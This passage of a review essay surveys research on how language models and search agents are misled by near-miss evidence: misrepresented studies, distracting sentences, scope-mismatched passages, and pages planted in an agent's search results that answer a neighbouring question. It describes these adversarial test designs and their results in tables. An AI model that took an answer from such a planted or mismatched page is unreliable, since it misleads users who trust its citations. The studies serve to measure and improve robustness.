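The results for GPT-4 support the same conclusion. Glockner and colleagues gave it the claim, the accurate premise and the relevant fact about the study, and asked for the false premise and its type. Its first choice of type was right for 31.7% of the gaps, compared with 22.3% for Llama 2 and 13.1% for random guessing. But when people reviewed a sample of its answers, they estimated that 87% of its false premises would bridge the gap, with the better of two prompts. When the prompt supplied the false premise, GPT-4 named the type correctly up to 77% of the time. *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) later used the dataset to train smaller models on that narrower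 task.

This was an easy version of the problem because the model received the one fact that exposed each gap, and because every claim was false, so it never had to decide whether anything was wrong. The dataset is also narrow, since all the claims come from one organisation's articles up to January 2023 and most concern COVID-19.

### Finding the mismatch in the study itself

*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) makes the task more realistic with a second dataset, MISSCIPLUS. The first dataset, MISSCI, describes the studies in the fact-checkers' words, chosen to make the problem obvious to non-experts. MISSCIPLUS links 114 of the arguments to passages from the studies themselves. Annotators found a matching passage for only 72% of the facts that exposed a gap, so some mismatches may not be visible in any single passage.

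Finding the passage that seemed to support a claim was easier than finding the passages that undermined it. To find the supporting passage, the models chose from a small set that annotators had already examined. GPT-4 ranked a correct passage first for 74% of the claims, and ordinary word search did so for 55%. To find the undermining passages, the search methods had to rank every passage in the study. The best embedding model ranked an undermining passage first for 65% of the claims, but its top ten passages exposed only 61% of the gaps, compared with 44% for ten passages in random order.

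A sentence reporting that researchers infected a cell line becomes an objection only when read alongside a claim about patients. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the embedding model succeeded because these passages resembled the supporting passage in wording or topic, and that it did not detect what made them a problem.

Scientific prose also made the gaps harder to explain. GPT-4 Turbo identified at least one gap in 62% of the arguments when given the fact-checkers' descriptions, but in 45% when given the original passages with the same prompt.

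The team then tested whether models would accept the false claims. They first trained small fact-checking models, based on DeBERTaV3, on three existing datasets of scientific or health claims. The models scored between 82% and 91% on claims like those in their training data. But when given passages from the misrepresented studies, they marked 37% to 56% of 84 false claims as supported, depending on the training data. Training that produced high scores on standard fact-checking tests evidently did not teach the models to reliably detect when true evidence fails to support a claim.

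Larger language models made the same mistake. Glockner and colleagues asked four of them about the claims, first from memory and then with the relevant passages. They used 100 true health claims from other datasets for comparison.

| Model | False claims accepted from memory | False claims accepted with passages | True claims accepted from memory | True claims accepted with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
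| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 23.8% | 29.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3 | 8.3% | 44.4% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% | 55.0% |

Reading the study made every model more likely to accept the false claim about it. For GPT-4, the passages raised acceptance of false claims by 24 points and of true claims by only 5. The training data probably included debunkings of many of these false claims, which would explain why the models accepted so few from memory. It would not include a debunking of a new claim that nobody had yet checked.

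Telling the models to look for fallacies did not solve the problem, because they flagged far too many true claims. In preliminary tests, they reported a fallacy in 85% to 99% of the false claims and in 78% to 99% of the true ones.

All four models are now several generations old. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) repeated the test on the same 84 false claims with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B. The models could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". The table gives the share of "incorrect" answers for the results the paper discusses in detail.

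| Model | Prompt | Selected passages | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | Detailed | 69.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Detailed | 77.0% | 73.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 never scored above 44.6%. Detailed fact-checking instructions more than doubled GPT-5's score on full studies. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model accepted the claims, because it may have answered "not enough information". That answer is defensible for a study of cell cultures, which does not show that the drug fails in patients. But the test included no true claims, so a model could also have scored well simply by answering "incorrect" more readily.

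The models' explanations often differed from the experts'. With the detailed prompt and the full study, GPT-5 matched a HealthFeedback reviewer's reasoning on only 32.1% of the claims. Yet 82% of its individual lines of reasoning either matched the reviewer's or passed a check that they were true to the study, relevant and sufficient. That figure may be too high, because GPT-5 was one of the three models judging relevance and sufficiency. But the human annotators also found different valid objections to the same claim, which is consistent with this result.

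### Claims about numbers

Numerical claims are closer to what people ask search agents. *QuanTemp* (Venktesh and Anand, 2024) collects about 15,500 real claims that involve quantities or dates, and the fact-checking competition CheckThat! 2025 used them for one of its tasks.

One of these claims was that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had broken election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on April 6, 2021. West Bengal was holding a state election, and campaigning had to stop 48 hours before a vote. But the state voted in phases, and the part of Howrah where he spoke did not vote until April 10. The rally and the rule were both real, but the claim was wrong because the ban had not yet started there.

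The competition allowed three verdicts: true, false and conflicting. "Conflicting" covered evidence that was ambiguous, partly supportive or contradictory, so evidence that nearly matched a claim would have received the same label as sources that disagreed with each other. Competitors found this verdict difficult. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 whose F1 on conflicting claims was 0.82 on their validation data but 0.32 on the test data. Its reported macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.42. Anik and colleagues suspect that the model had learned patterns peculiar to the validation data.

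Better evidence improved verdicts only modestly. Venktesh, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, gathered new evidence for the same claims, excluding fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim. Searching with the claim alone retrieved 32% of the relevant evidence in the first ten results. Queries derived from the fact-checkers' articles raised this to 54%, but the macro-F1 of the verdicts rose only from 55.3 to 58.9. The researchers attribute this small gain mainly to models' poor grasp of numbers in context, such as ranges and thresholds.

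Their results also cast doubt on whether the "conflicting" label tests how a model uses evidence. A classifier that saw no evidence scored 47.4 on it, and one with the best queries scored 50.3. If a model can do almost as well from the wording of a claim alone, a good score is a poor measure of whether it compared the claim with its sources.

A case from Chen, He and Li shows how scoring against an official verdict can penalise an agent for caution about a mismatch. The claim, made in 2020, was that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas. An agent without the AFP instructions found estimates of 53% to 54%, including one of 53.52% for 2022, and considered them close enough. It answered "supported", which matched the official verdict. The agent with the instructions looked for a 2020 statistic and found only a presidential speech that gave 52% without a source. It answered that there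 was not enough evidence, which the benchmark counted as an error.

A better answer than either verdict would be that the claim is about right, with a note that the estimate is for 2022. A two-year gap probably matters little for a figure that changes slowly, so rejecting the estimate altogether was too strict. The first agent's explanation mentioned the year, but the benchmark scored only the verdict.

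### Overgeneralised research summaries

It is unclear how common mismatches are in real scientific papers, according to *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), a report on a competition in checking claims from such papers. But researchers have directly measured one kind of mismatch in AI summaries.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. It looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as a statement about patients in general based on a result for the patients in one trial. The most common mismatch in SciFact-Open is also a broad claim resting on narrower evidence, but here the model writes the claim. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did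 so in 26% to 73% of cases.

The models also overgeneralised more than people did. In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for models as for humans (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in probability is smaller than this odds ratio might suggest. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 35% of the models' summaries would.

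Newer models tended to overgeneralise more than earlier ones, according to the study's preprint, although the newest it names, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. An agent that relies on an overgeneralised summary may never see the qualifier it needs to check, because the summary has left it out.

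## Experiments that give a model one mismatched passage

Fact-checkers' articles describe past mismatches, which often have several causes. An experimenter can isolate one cause by giving a model a question and a short passage, then changing a single detail in the passage. Researchers first ran such tests on reading-comprehension systems, years before search agents became common.

### Distracting sentences and unanswerable questions

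In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and picks out the words that answer a question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph named John Elway. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," and a system that had answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean". A program made these sentences by altering names, numbers and other words in the question, adding a made-up answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar.

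When Jia and Liang added whichever candidate sentence lowered the score most, the average F1 score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. With a sentence chosen at random, the systems lost about 29 points on average and human readers lost 3.4. The added sentences resemble near-miss evidence because each gives a value of the right type for a different scope. However, they were invented, so a system that knew the facts could have rejected them as false.

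Retraining helped less than it first appeared to. Jia and Liang trained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the made-up answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few wrong answers it had seen in training.

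In these tests, the paragraph always contained the correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) studied what happens when it does not. For a new version of the dataset, SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph could not answer, although it contained something that looked like an answer. One paragraph gives a sea-level projection of 9–88 cm from a "Third Assessment Report", and a crowdworker asked what the fourth report projected. In a sample of 100 questions, 21% swapped an entity, number or date in this way, and another 4% added a condition that nothing in the paragraph met. As an example of an added condition, a crowdworker asked after which battle Union forces left Jacksonville for good, but the paragraph described them returning and holding the city.

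The best system scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the crowdworkers had in mind.

By June 2021, the top system on Stanford University's leaderboard for the test had reached 93.2. But systems could train on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions written in the same way, and the skill did not generalize. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 frontier language models on 20 datasets, which included vague questions and outdated information. The models were still poor at abstaining, and larger ones did little better. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, although a carefully written system prompt increased it.

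In SQuAD 2.0, a model should abstain when the passage does not match the question. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) instead collects questions whose correct answers depend on time or place. For instance, the player with the most three-point shots in the NBA was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. Zhang and Choi estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set of real search queries, are of this kind. Even with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, the retrieval systems they tested were about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the systems' training data was collected than on questions whose answers had not.

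### One question and three passages

Wang and colleagues built MISLEADQA partly from these questions. Of its 959 multiple-choice items, 400 come from records of US state minimum wages, 367 from SituatedQA and 192 from AmbigDocs, the set of questions about entities that share a name. Each item comes with gold, near-miss and false passages. One question is who was prime minister of India on February 10, 2012.

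- Gold: Manmohan Singh was prime minister on that date.
- Near-miss: Atal Bihari Vajpayee was prime minister in 2002.
- False: Atal Bihari Vajpayee was prime minister on February 10, 2012.

The near-miss and false passages suggest the same wrong answer, called the lure, which allows a direct comparison between them. The five options are the correct answer, the lure, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information". Each model answered every question under eight conditions: with no passage, with each of the three passages alone, and with the gold passage plus either the near-miss or the false one, in both orders.

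The six models were three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B, all open-weight and with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues looked mainly at the questions each model answered correctly with no passage, between 388 and 512 per model. If a model chose the lure when given the passage, the passage had probably caused the change.

| Passages supplied | Correct | Lure | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
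|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss only | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| False only | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Near-miss and gold | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| False and gold | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

When the models erred, they mostly chose the wrong option related to the near-miss passage. If the passage had only made them less certain, their errors would have spread across all the wrong options, but the two unrelated ones together received 1.7% of the answers.

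The gap between 29.3% and 75.4% shows that most of the models responded to scope to some extent, because a model that ignored it would have chosen the lure equally often in both cases. The higher figure is only partly a failure, because a model given only a false passage must choose between its memory and the document, and people who supply a document often want the model to follow it.

Adding the gold passage almost eliminated the effect of the near miss, whichever came first. When the gold passage was paired with the false passage instead, models chose the lure 3.9% of the time if the gold passage came first and 38.1% if the false one did. The passages followed the question in the prompt, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and the test cannot separate the effects of being first and being closest. The results suggest that a near miss is most dangerous to a search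 agent when it is the only relevant passage the agent has found.

### Why the average hides large differences

OLMo 2 raises the average considerably. It chose the lure almost as often with a near-miss passage (72.8% of questions) as with a false one (76.7%). The other five models chose it on 16.4% to 26.1% of questions with a near-miss passage, averaging 20.6%.

The results also depended heavily on where the questions came from:

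| Source | What differs | Lure with near-miss only | Lure with false only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA | Place | 7.6% | 37.3% |
| SituatedQA | Time | 28.0% | 82.5% |
| Minimum wages | Place | 31.0% | 99.6% |
| Minimum wages | Time | 35.9% | 98.5% |
| AmbigDocs | Entity | 73.6% | 94.7% |

The last column roughly shows how firmly the models held their original answers. They often kept their answers to the SituatedQA questions about place even when a passage contradicted them. On minimum wages they almost always accepted a false figure but resisted roughly two-thirds of the near misses, so they must have been reading the date or the state. On AmbigDocs they did not reliably keep their original answers or notice the detail that didn't match. A passage about the wrong Adams Township repeats the name in the question and differs mainly in the county, which may be easy to overlook. But all of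 the entity mismatches came from AmbigDocs, so the high rate could reflect its obscure subjects or its wording as much as the type of mismatch.

Some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues took 200 of the questions and rearranged the options twice. Only about 62% of the answers that had been correct without a passage stayed correct in all three arrangements. On the questions with consistently correct answers, models chose the lure 17.6% of the time after near-miss passages and 57.9% of the time after false ones. Without OLMo 2, the near-miss rate was 9.5%. The headline figure therefore overstates how easy it is to mislead a model that really knows the answer.

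The results do not include how often near misses misled models on questions they could not answer unaided. People mostly use search for questions like these, and a model with no answer of its own has less basis for rejecting the passage.

### Recognising a mismatch and still choosing the lure

A model might choose the lure because it never noticed the mismatch. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed each model one passage at a time for the same 200 questions and asked whether the passage referred to the entity, time and place in the question, regardless of whether it was true. The models correctly judged all the gold passages and 96% of the false ones applicable. They judged only 62.4% of the near-miss passages inapplicable, although each one stated its scope.

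| Model | Near-miss passages judged inapplicable | Lure chosen on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 13 of 99 |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% | 10 of 91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% | 4 of 58 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 38 of 61 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46% | 5 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 6 of 32 |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with no passage. On average, the models still chose the lure on 20.3% of the questions where they had recognised the mismatch, or about 12% if OLMo 2 is excluded. When they judged the near miss applicable, they chose the lure on an average of 66.1% of questions, though one model contributed only a single question to that average.

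Recognizing a mismatch is clearly associated with better answers, but the two skills vary separately across models. Gemma 3 noticed nearly every mismatch and still chose the lure on 13% of those questions. Qwen3 32B noticed fewer than half, and fewer than the smaller Qwen3 14B, yet it rarely chose the lure when it did notice. The models judged whether the passage matched and answered the question in separate requests, so a correct judgement does not prove that a model recognized the mismatch when it answered. A later section discusses possible explanations for the gap between noticing and answering.

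### Telling models to use only applicable evidence

If models can often recognise a mismatch when asked, an instruction might prompt them to check for one. Wang and colleagues told the models to use only passages about the exact entity, time, population and conditions in the question, and not to correct those passages with outside knowledge. The models were to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory.

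| Passages supplied | Prompt | Correct | Lure | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss only | Original | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Near-miss only | With instruction | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% | 0.1% |
| Gold only | Original | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Gold only | With instruction | 91.3% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 4.8% |

When models were given only a near-miss passage, the share of lure answers roughly halved. OLMo 2 again accounted for much of the remainder, choosing the lure 62.6% of the time, while the other five models averaged about 5.5%. Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, but those answers came from memory, and models were instructed to abstain rather than use it.

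With gold evidence, correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, which is a real loss because the passage contained the answer. Excessive caution explains little of the drop, since abstention rose by less than one point and most of the lost answers became wrong ones. The losses came largely from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which fell to 77.9% and 81.3%, while the other four models stayed between 93.0% and 99.4%. The longer prompt may have confused those two when they had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. The instruction changed several things at once, so the test cannot show which part of it caused the drop.

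### Limits of the design

Some features of MISLEADQA make the mistake easier to avoid than it would be in practice. The passages are short and state their scope, the model often knows the answer already, and "Insufficient information" is always an option. Other features make the mistake harder to avoid. The models had to reply with one letter, and Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, whereas a search agent can usually reason before it answers and search again if a page has the wrong year. Because these features have opposite effects, 29.3% is not an estimate of how often agents make the mistake.

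The main scoring also rewards models for answering from memory instead of flagging the mismatch. Suppose a model has only the passage about Nebraska's minimum wage in 1998 and answers $4.25 for 1997. The test counts this as a success, although the model ignored the passage. If a search agent did the same and cited the page, its answer would be right but the citation would not support it. The best reply would be that the page gives $5.15 for 1998 and does not cover 1997, perhaps with $4.25 as an unconfirmed recollection. The five answer options don't allow this reply. A model that chooses $5.15 might have added a warning in a written answer, and a model that abstains may not know what is wrong with the passage.

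Wang and colleagues note that they tested no leading models, but readers of such studies often overlook this limitation. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 survey of research on AI evaluation, estimated that 52.5% of abstracts generalise from the particular models tested to "AI" as a whole, which is itself a mismatch of scope. The survey did not establish whether newer models would have changed any given result.

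### True but misleading hints

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested some better-known models with a looser kind of near miss. It uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in English and Farsi. Each has a true explanation that gives the answer and a true hint that points to something else. One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. She was Swiss, but the hint describes his 1931 marriage to a German student without mentioning that it was his second.

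The table shows the share of English questions that five of the nine models answered correctly.

| Model | Nothing added | Hint | Explanation | Hint and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 58.3% | 24.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 26.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 17.0% | 98.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 15.5% | 92.9% | 57.3% |

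Across all nine models, the hint cut accuracy from 48.3% to 22.8% and raised the share of answers that matched it from 22.7% to 67.1%. GPT-4o's 44.0% may be wrong. The paper reports the same results in every category for GPT-4o in Farsi with nothing added, which suggests a copying error in one of the two places.

These rates are higher than those in MISLEADQA partly because the models had no way to abstain. A model that doesn't know where Jamalzadeh's first wife came from may reasonably guess Germany, the only one of the four options the hint supports. But guessing does not fully explain the rates, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 must have got wrong at least 58% of the questions it had answered correctly without the hint, since its overall accuracy fell by that proportion.

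The last column shows that gold evidence does not always cancel out a near miss. Llama 3.1 8B, which took both tests, chose the lure on just 0.1% of MISLEADQA questions when it had both passages, but in TruthTrap its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.3% when the hint was added to the explanation. MISLEADQA counted only questions that the model could already answer, and its near-miss passages always stated their scope. TruthTrap counted every question, and annotators rewrote hints that were not misleading enough. The hint had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o when they also had the explanation, so stronger models may cope better with a near miss once they have the right evidence too.

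When Shafiei and colleagues asked separately whether the English hints were true, the models labelled only 45% of them true, although all were. Hints that a model had labelled uncertain changed its answer 50% of the time, compared with 38% for hints it had labelled true. This is probably because the models were uncertain about hints on topics where they had little knowledge, and their own answers on those topics were also uncertain.

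### Evidence from stronger models

*SIN-Bench* (2026) tested models on a related task, judging whether evidence from scientific papers was enough to support an answer. The models were nearly perfect at rejecting irrelevant evidence. When the answer was correct but the evidence was ambiguous or insufficient, accuracy was 41.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 20.8% for GPT-5. The correct answer may have made the evidence look better than it was. This error differs from choosing a lure, but an agent that made it would cite pages that do not support its claims.

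Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped check the questions in MISLEADQA. They looked for several kinds of flaw, including near-miss passages that differed from the question in more than one respect. Together they flagged 266 of the 1,100 candidates, but a human reviewer did not confirm the problem in 155 of these. The reviewer did not publish a count of flaws that both models missed, so these figures show over-flagging but not how well the models detect real mismatches.

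Near-miss values also appear in the errors of recent models. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) describes a question about Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's income limit for parents in July 2025. That figure was correct for Iowa and also matched two of Oklahoma's earlier limits. Of the wrong answers that nine models gave consistently, 58.6% matched the current figure for another state. When Feng also compared the answers with older and alternative figures for the state in question, the share that matched only another state's figure fell to 33.1%.

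An answer alone therefore does not show where a model got it. Even in MISLEADQA, the models chose the lure on 22.6% of all questions when they had no passage. Wang and colleagues could attribute later choices of the lure to the passage only because they began with questions that the models had answered correctly without one.

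## Experiments on agents that search and call tools

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the passage and the model answered in one step. A search agent chooses its own evidence. *AgentIR* (2026), a paper on search engines for such agents, points out that the agent bases each new query on everything that has happened before it. If the agent finds a near miss on the third turn, that near miss is part of its input on every later turn. The agent may report it as the answer, or treat it as fact and base further searches on it.

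Suppose a question asks for the age of a man's wife, and the agent identifies the wrong man. *PANINI-DR* (2026) points out that the agent could then find accurate information about that man's wife and calculate her age correctly, yet still give a wrong answer. A fact-checker who compared each page with the sentence it supports would find no error. More searching may not help either, because the new queries contain the wrong name. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) makes the same point about research agents in general, saying that once an agent has picked a direction, its later searches stay within it.

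### How an early assumption narrows a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) wrote small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents each, so that no model could already know the answers. They gave ten models a keyword search tool and a limited number of calls. In one test, the user added a guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. When the guess was wrong, accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models with usable results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

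The models that lost accuracy went wrong at different stages. When the user offered a wrong guess, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches were 55.5 percentage points less likely to return any document supporting the right answer, so it often had no evidence to correct the guess. This is partly because a keyword search for the wrong name returns documents containing that name. MiniMax M2.5 often opened the contrary evidence but still appeared to follow the user's guess in 45% of those runs.

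The order of search results also mattered. When Xiao and Yu listed the document supporting the wrong answer above the one supporting the right answer, wrong answers rose by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of the ten models, including 26 points for Opus 5. Order had almost no detectable effect when the models received all the evidence in full at the start. This difference may not come from searching alone, because the searching agents saw only nine-word snippets until they opened a document. The documents also contradicted each other, so the wrong ones were closer to false evidence than to near misses.

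### True pages about a neighbouring question

Zhang, Huang and colleagues at Duke University (2026) tested near misses directly in *Lazy Grounding*. The title is their term for an agent finding the true answer to a similar question and giving it as the answer to the one it was asked. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each as a neighbouring question with a different answer. One original question asks how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, and the answer is 123. The neighbouring question asks about 2023, and its answer, 108, is the lure for an agent asked about 2024.

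For each question, the team then wrote ten pages that answered its neighbour, and mixed them with the ordinary results inside the agents' search tool. The team kept them off the public web, where the pages could have contaminated later tests. A ranking model chose the ten results closest to the agent's query, so the agent saw an added page only if it resembled what the agent was looking for. The three agents had the same tools and differed only in the model: Tongyi DeepResearch (an open model with 30 billion parameters), GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent attempted every question three times with the added pages and three times without.

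| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without added pages | Accuracy with them | Change (95% interval) | Runs that gave the lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | xbench | 69.3% | 52.0% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −10.7) | 27.0% |
| Tongyi | GAIA | 66.0% | 57.3% | −8.7 (−16.3 to −1.0) | 17.7% |
| Tongyi | BrowseComp+ | 27.0% | 19.3% | −7.7 (−14.7 to −0.7) | 36.3% |
| Tongyi | HLE | 28.7% | 26.7% | −2.0 (−9.0 to +5.0) | 17.7% |
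| GPT-5 mini | xbench | 65.0% | 52.7% | −12.3 (−19.0 to −5.7) | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | GAIA | 59.0% | 53.3% | −5.7 (−14.0 to +2.7) | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | BrowseComp+ | 31.7% | 22.0% | −9.7 (−18.0 to −1.7) | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | HLE | 30.7% | 24.3% | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.3) | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | xbench | 74.3% | 71.0% | −3.3 (−9.0 to +2.0) | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 62.3% | 57.0% | −5.3 (−11.7 to +1.0) | 10.7% |
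| Gemini 3 Flash | BrowseComp+ | 43.0% | 52.3% | +9.3 (+1.7 to +17.0) | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HLE | 46.7% | 44.7% | −2.0 (−8.0 to +4.3) | 13.7% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the 12 model-benchmark pairs, and the agents answered with the lure in about 19% of runs. Accuracy fell in eleven of the pairs, and in six of those the drop was too large to attribute to the choice of questions. Figures for single pairs can be unreliable. For example, Tongyi's rate of answering with the lure on BrowseComp+ had a standard deviation of 24 points over only three runs.

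The rate at which the agents gave the lure was higher than their drop in accuracy because they often gave it on questions they would have got wrong anyway. On xbench, Tongyi gave the lure in 41.3% of the cases it had got wrong without the added pages and in 20.7% of the cases it had got right without them. The second figure is more worrying because in those cases a true page apparently led Tongyi to replace a correct answer with the lure.

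False evidence seems to mislead agents more often. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted web search results and found that 14 models adopted the corrupted results 68.0% of the time on average. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is in the same direction as in the single-passage tests by Wang and colleagues.

These results measure robustness under pressure, not how often such errors happen, because an ordinary search rarely returns several pages written to answer almost the same question. Some of the accuracy may also have been lost because every page added to the top ten pushed a real result off the list. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that this kind of crowding can end a search early. As the number of repeated pages rose from one to eight, the share of searches that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72% to 20–31%.

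Three annotators checked 40 of the rewritten questions. The lure was wrong for the original question in all 40, but they confirmed it as the right answer to the neighbouring question in only 34. In the other six, the added page may have given the agent false evidence rather than true evidence about the neighbouring question.

### Opening pages, timing and format

An agent's ordinary score did not predict how well it coped with the added pages. Tongyi and Gemini 3 Flash scored similarly on xbench without them, but Tongyi lost 17.3 points when they were added and Gemini lost 3.3. Zhang and colleagues examined one run per question for each model and found added pages among the search results in all 100. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini in 2. An agent could also see the lure without opening a page, because the search snippet could contain it. Gemini gave the lure as its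 answer in 7.7% of its xbench runs, so it probably took some of these answers from snippets.

To test whether timing matters, the researchers added a single page to the top of Tongyi's search results on an early, middle or late turn. Tongyi gave the lure on 9% of 100 questions when the page appeared early, 10% in the middle and 15% late. The six-question difference between early and late could easily be chance, though a late near miss could plausibly mislead Tongyi more often because the agent has less time left to find something better.

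The format of the page also made a small difference. On 100 GAIA questions, Tongyi gave the lure 23% of the time when the pages presented it in a labelled answer field and 19% when they stated it in ordinary prose. With the labelled field, it gave the lure on 10 of the 60 questions it had previously answered correctly, but its overall accuracy fell by only one point. It must therefore have correctly answered at least nine questions it had failed before, either by luck or because the added pages helped.

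### Wrong turns and useful clues

One question asked for the ID number, in the chemistry database PubChem, of the heaviest chemical that met certain conditions. The neighbouring question asked for the same chemical's molecular weight, which is 325.8. Tongyi found this figure and noted that it "appears to be a molecular weight", so it recognised that this was the wrong quantity. It then searched for a compound with that weight and answered 160966, but the correct answer was 4192.

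Tongyi used the molecular weight in place of the conditions in the question, although a molecular weight does not identify a compound. Using the weight was not unreasonable in itself, because it was correct for the right chemical and could have helped to check candidates. The study counts this run as wrong but not as a case of giving the lure, so the rates in the table do not include errors of this kind. A test that checked only whether the agent had noticed the mismatch would have passed this run.

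Near misses, pages that answer a neighbouring question, can also help. In another case, the question described a short-lived games company and asked for the protagonist of a game it had adapted for a console with very little memory. Without the added pages, Gemini 3 Flash incorrectly answered "Bounty Bob". With them, it learned that the game was *Venture*, looked up the protagonist and correctly answered "Winky". Clues like this probably explain at least part of its rise from 43.0% to 52.3% on BrowseComp+, where questions require several steps and a true intermediate fact is useful.

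A further test with Tongyi fits this explanation. It answered 49.5% of questions correctly when the ten added pages all concerned one neighbouring question, and 73.0% when they covered several neighbouring questions. Without any added pages, it averaged only about 48% over the four benchmarks, though this comparison is rough because the questions were not the same. The varied pages may have given Tongyi more information about the subject, and may also have made the differences between the questions harder to overlook.

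Removing every near miss from an agent's results would therefore throw away useful evidence, so the agent needs to keep track of what each page is about. When GPT-5 mini and Tongyi had to count the singer Mercedes Sosa's studio albums from 2000 to 2009, both saw pages that gave the count only from 2001 onward. GPT-5 mini repeated that count, while Tongyi noticed that 2000 was missing, checked the list of albums and gave the right number.

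### An instruction to check the constraints

Zhang and colleagues also tried a short addition to the prompt. They told the agent to keep the original question and its constraints fixed, and to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The agent could use evidence about a related question to guide further searches, but it was not to use the related question's answer unless that answer also satisfied the original question.

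| GPT-5 mini on xbench | Accuracy without added pages | Accuracy with them | Runs that gave the lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 64.0% | 52.0% | 20.7% |
| With the instruction | 64.3% | 53.7% | 14.3% |

The instruction cut the share of runs that gave the lure by 6.4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0), with no apparent harm to ordinary searches. But accuracy with the added pages rose by only 1.7 points, so in most of the runs where the instruction prevented the lure, the agent presumably gave another wrong answer or none. The researchers scored only the final answer, so the result does not show whether the agent told the reader that its evidence concerned a different question. They also tried the instruction on just one model and one benchmark.

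### Out-of-date answers from tools

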